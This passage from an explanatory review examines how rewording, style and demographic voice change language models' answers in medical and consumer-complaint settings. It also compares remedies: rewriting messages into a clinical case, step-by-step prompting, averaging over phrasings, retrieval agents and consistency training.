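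Most of that instability came from sources other than the writer's apparent background. For Jev, the effects of style that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, incidental differences in wording, the order of the options and noise. An audit with one rewriting model and no repeat runs could easily have attributed some of this variation to the writer's style.

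These results don't carry over directly to medicine. The prompt stated that only about 3% of complaints end in money, which encourages the systems to give most complaints the same answer. A symptom description also leaves more room for interpretation than a billing error. The rewriting was imperfect too, as one auditing model flagged fact changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and another flagged them in 11.7%.

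In 84 of Singh and colleagues' retellings of MedQA cases that dwell on money and work, the model that wrote them had added the entire original case at the end. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical retelling, so missing facts can't explain that drop. The gap was also about the same on MedQA's public test questions (9.0 points) as on its training questions (9.7), so memorization probably doesn't explain much of it. Neither result shows whether the models reacted to the patient's voice or to the new details that came with it.

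### What rewriting the message gains and loses

If surface features cause the errors, removing them before the model answers should help. Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical case halved the gap between voices for Singh and colleagues. This kind of rewriting corrected 57% of the answers that had been right in the clinical voice and wrong in the patient's voice, but it also turned 20% of the correct answers to the patient's voice into wrong ones.

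Telling the models to think step by step and ignore how the patient spoke was simpler than rewriting and worked as well on the socioeconomic and cultural voices, with 58.7% accuracy against 58.6% for rewriting. Rewriting produced a smaller gap only because accuracy on the clinical versions was 63.3%, compared with 66.3% under the simpler remedy. The gap between groups is therefore a poor measure of a remedy by itself, because it also narrows when the better group's accuracy falls.

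A fixed form with slots for symptoms, medications and test results reduced the gap about as much as prose did, but the answers were 7.1 points less accurate. Such a form probably has no slot for some clinical information.

When Li and colleagues rewrote real patients' messages in neutral third-person language, five models from 2025 gave shorter lists of possible diagnoses. A larger share of the diagnoses were plausible, but the lists included fewer of the most likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must rule out. The models also expressed less uncertainty and made more claims about the patient that the message didn't support.

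Part of the loss comes from shorter lists, since three diagnoses can't cover as much as six. The reference lists also came from three language models, and two clinicians both found something missing from the list of dangerous conditions for 10 of the 50 questions they checked. Still, the change went in the same direction across the models. Removing only the patients' own guesses and irrelevant details changed little, while tidying the format or calming the tone had a larger effect. For someone with an early sign of a serious illness, a worried message might therefore be safer than a neutral one.

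*Script Gap* (2025) found a similar problem with messages in Indian languages, which people often type in the Latin alphabet. When GPT-4o first converted the messages into the language's own script, it recognized fewer true emergencies. Alibaba's Qwen3-80B held up better overall but did worse in Punjabi and Kannada. Converting only the messages that the model was unsure about improved emergency detection in both models without worsening results in any language.

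Rewriting every consumer complaint in one plain style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, and the model kept nearly all of its sensitivity to the facts. But individual decisions were no more stable, and two of Jev's gaps reversed. Style therefore explains GPT-4o-mini's small differences between groups, but not the inconsistency a single customer would encounter.

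### Averaging, retrieval and training

Averaging over several phrasings should cancel effects that depend on the exact wording. Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the results. This reduced the variation in the systems' scores by about a fifth, but disagreement over who should get money fell by less than one percentage point. Three versions may be too few, or the rewrites may have shared quirks because one model wrote them all.

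When Xu and colleagues added an instruction to identify and disregard irrelevant details, the share of answers changed by edits that shouldn't matter rose from 1.2% to 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.3% to 10.5% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Looking up relevant documents before answering (retrieval) might help a model that doesn't know which findings separate two diseases. Chen and colleagues built an agent around Qwen3-32B that searches the medical literature for such findings and checks whether the patient has them. Among pairs where it got the first case right, the share in which it kept the old diagnosis for the second fell from 43% to 34%.

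That figure makes the agent look too good in one respect. The agent diagnosed many more first cases correctly than the plain model (69% compared with 40%), so it had more opportunities to keep an old diagnosis. Out of every 100 pairs, the agent kept the outdated diagnosis in 23, compared with 17 for the plain model. It also got both cases right in 24, compared with 12, so it was better at diagnosis but still often missed the changed facts.

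The researchers didn't test retrieval separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from it. The agent also had a store of solved cases covering the same 49 diseases, which it built while GPT-5 corrected its mistakes. Without that store, the rate fell only to 38%.

Training a model to answer reworded questions consistently has produced the largest measured gains in stability. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a small add-on to a model that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Rewording flipped 23 of 158 answers before training and 7 afterward. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three more wrong answers. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen*, similar training cut the flip rate from 74% to 13% on a second set of X-rays. The untrained model was right 78.7% of the time on that set, so its accuracy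 was a poor indicator of how unstable it was.

These results suggest that training can remove a good part of the sensitivity to wording. But a model that answered "no" to every question would never flip, so a lower flip rate is reassuring only if the model's answers still depend on the patient. The steady accuracy on the 158 questions is some evidence that they do. A direct check would be to swap in a different patient's X-ray, as *PSF-Med* does, and count how often the answer changes. Both training experiments used image models, and it's unknown whether the same method would make a chatbot's advice on patients' messages stable without making it less responsive to their symptoms.
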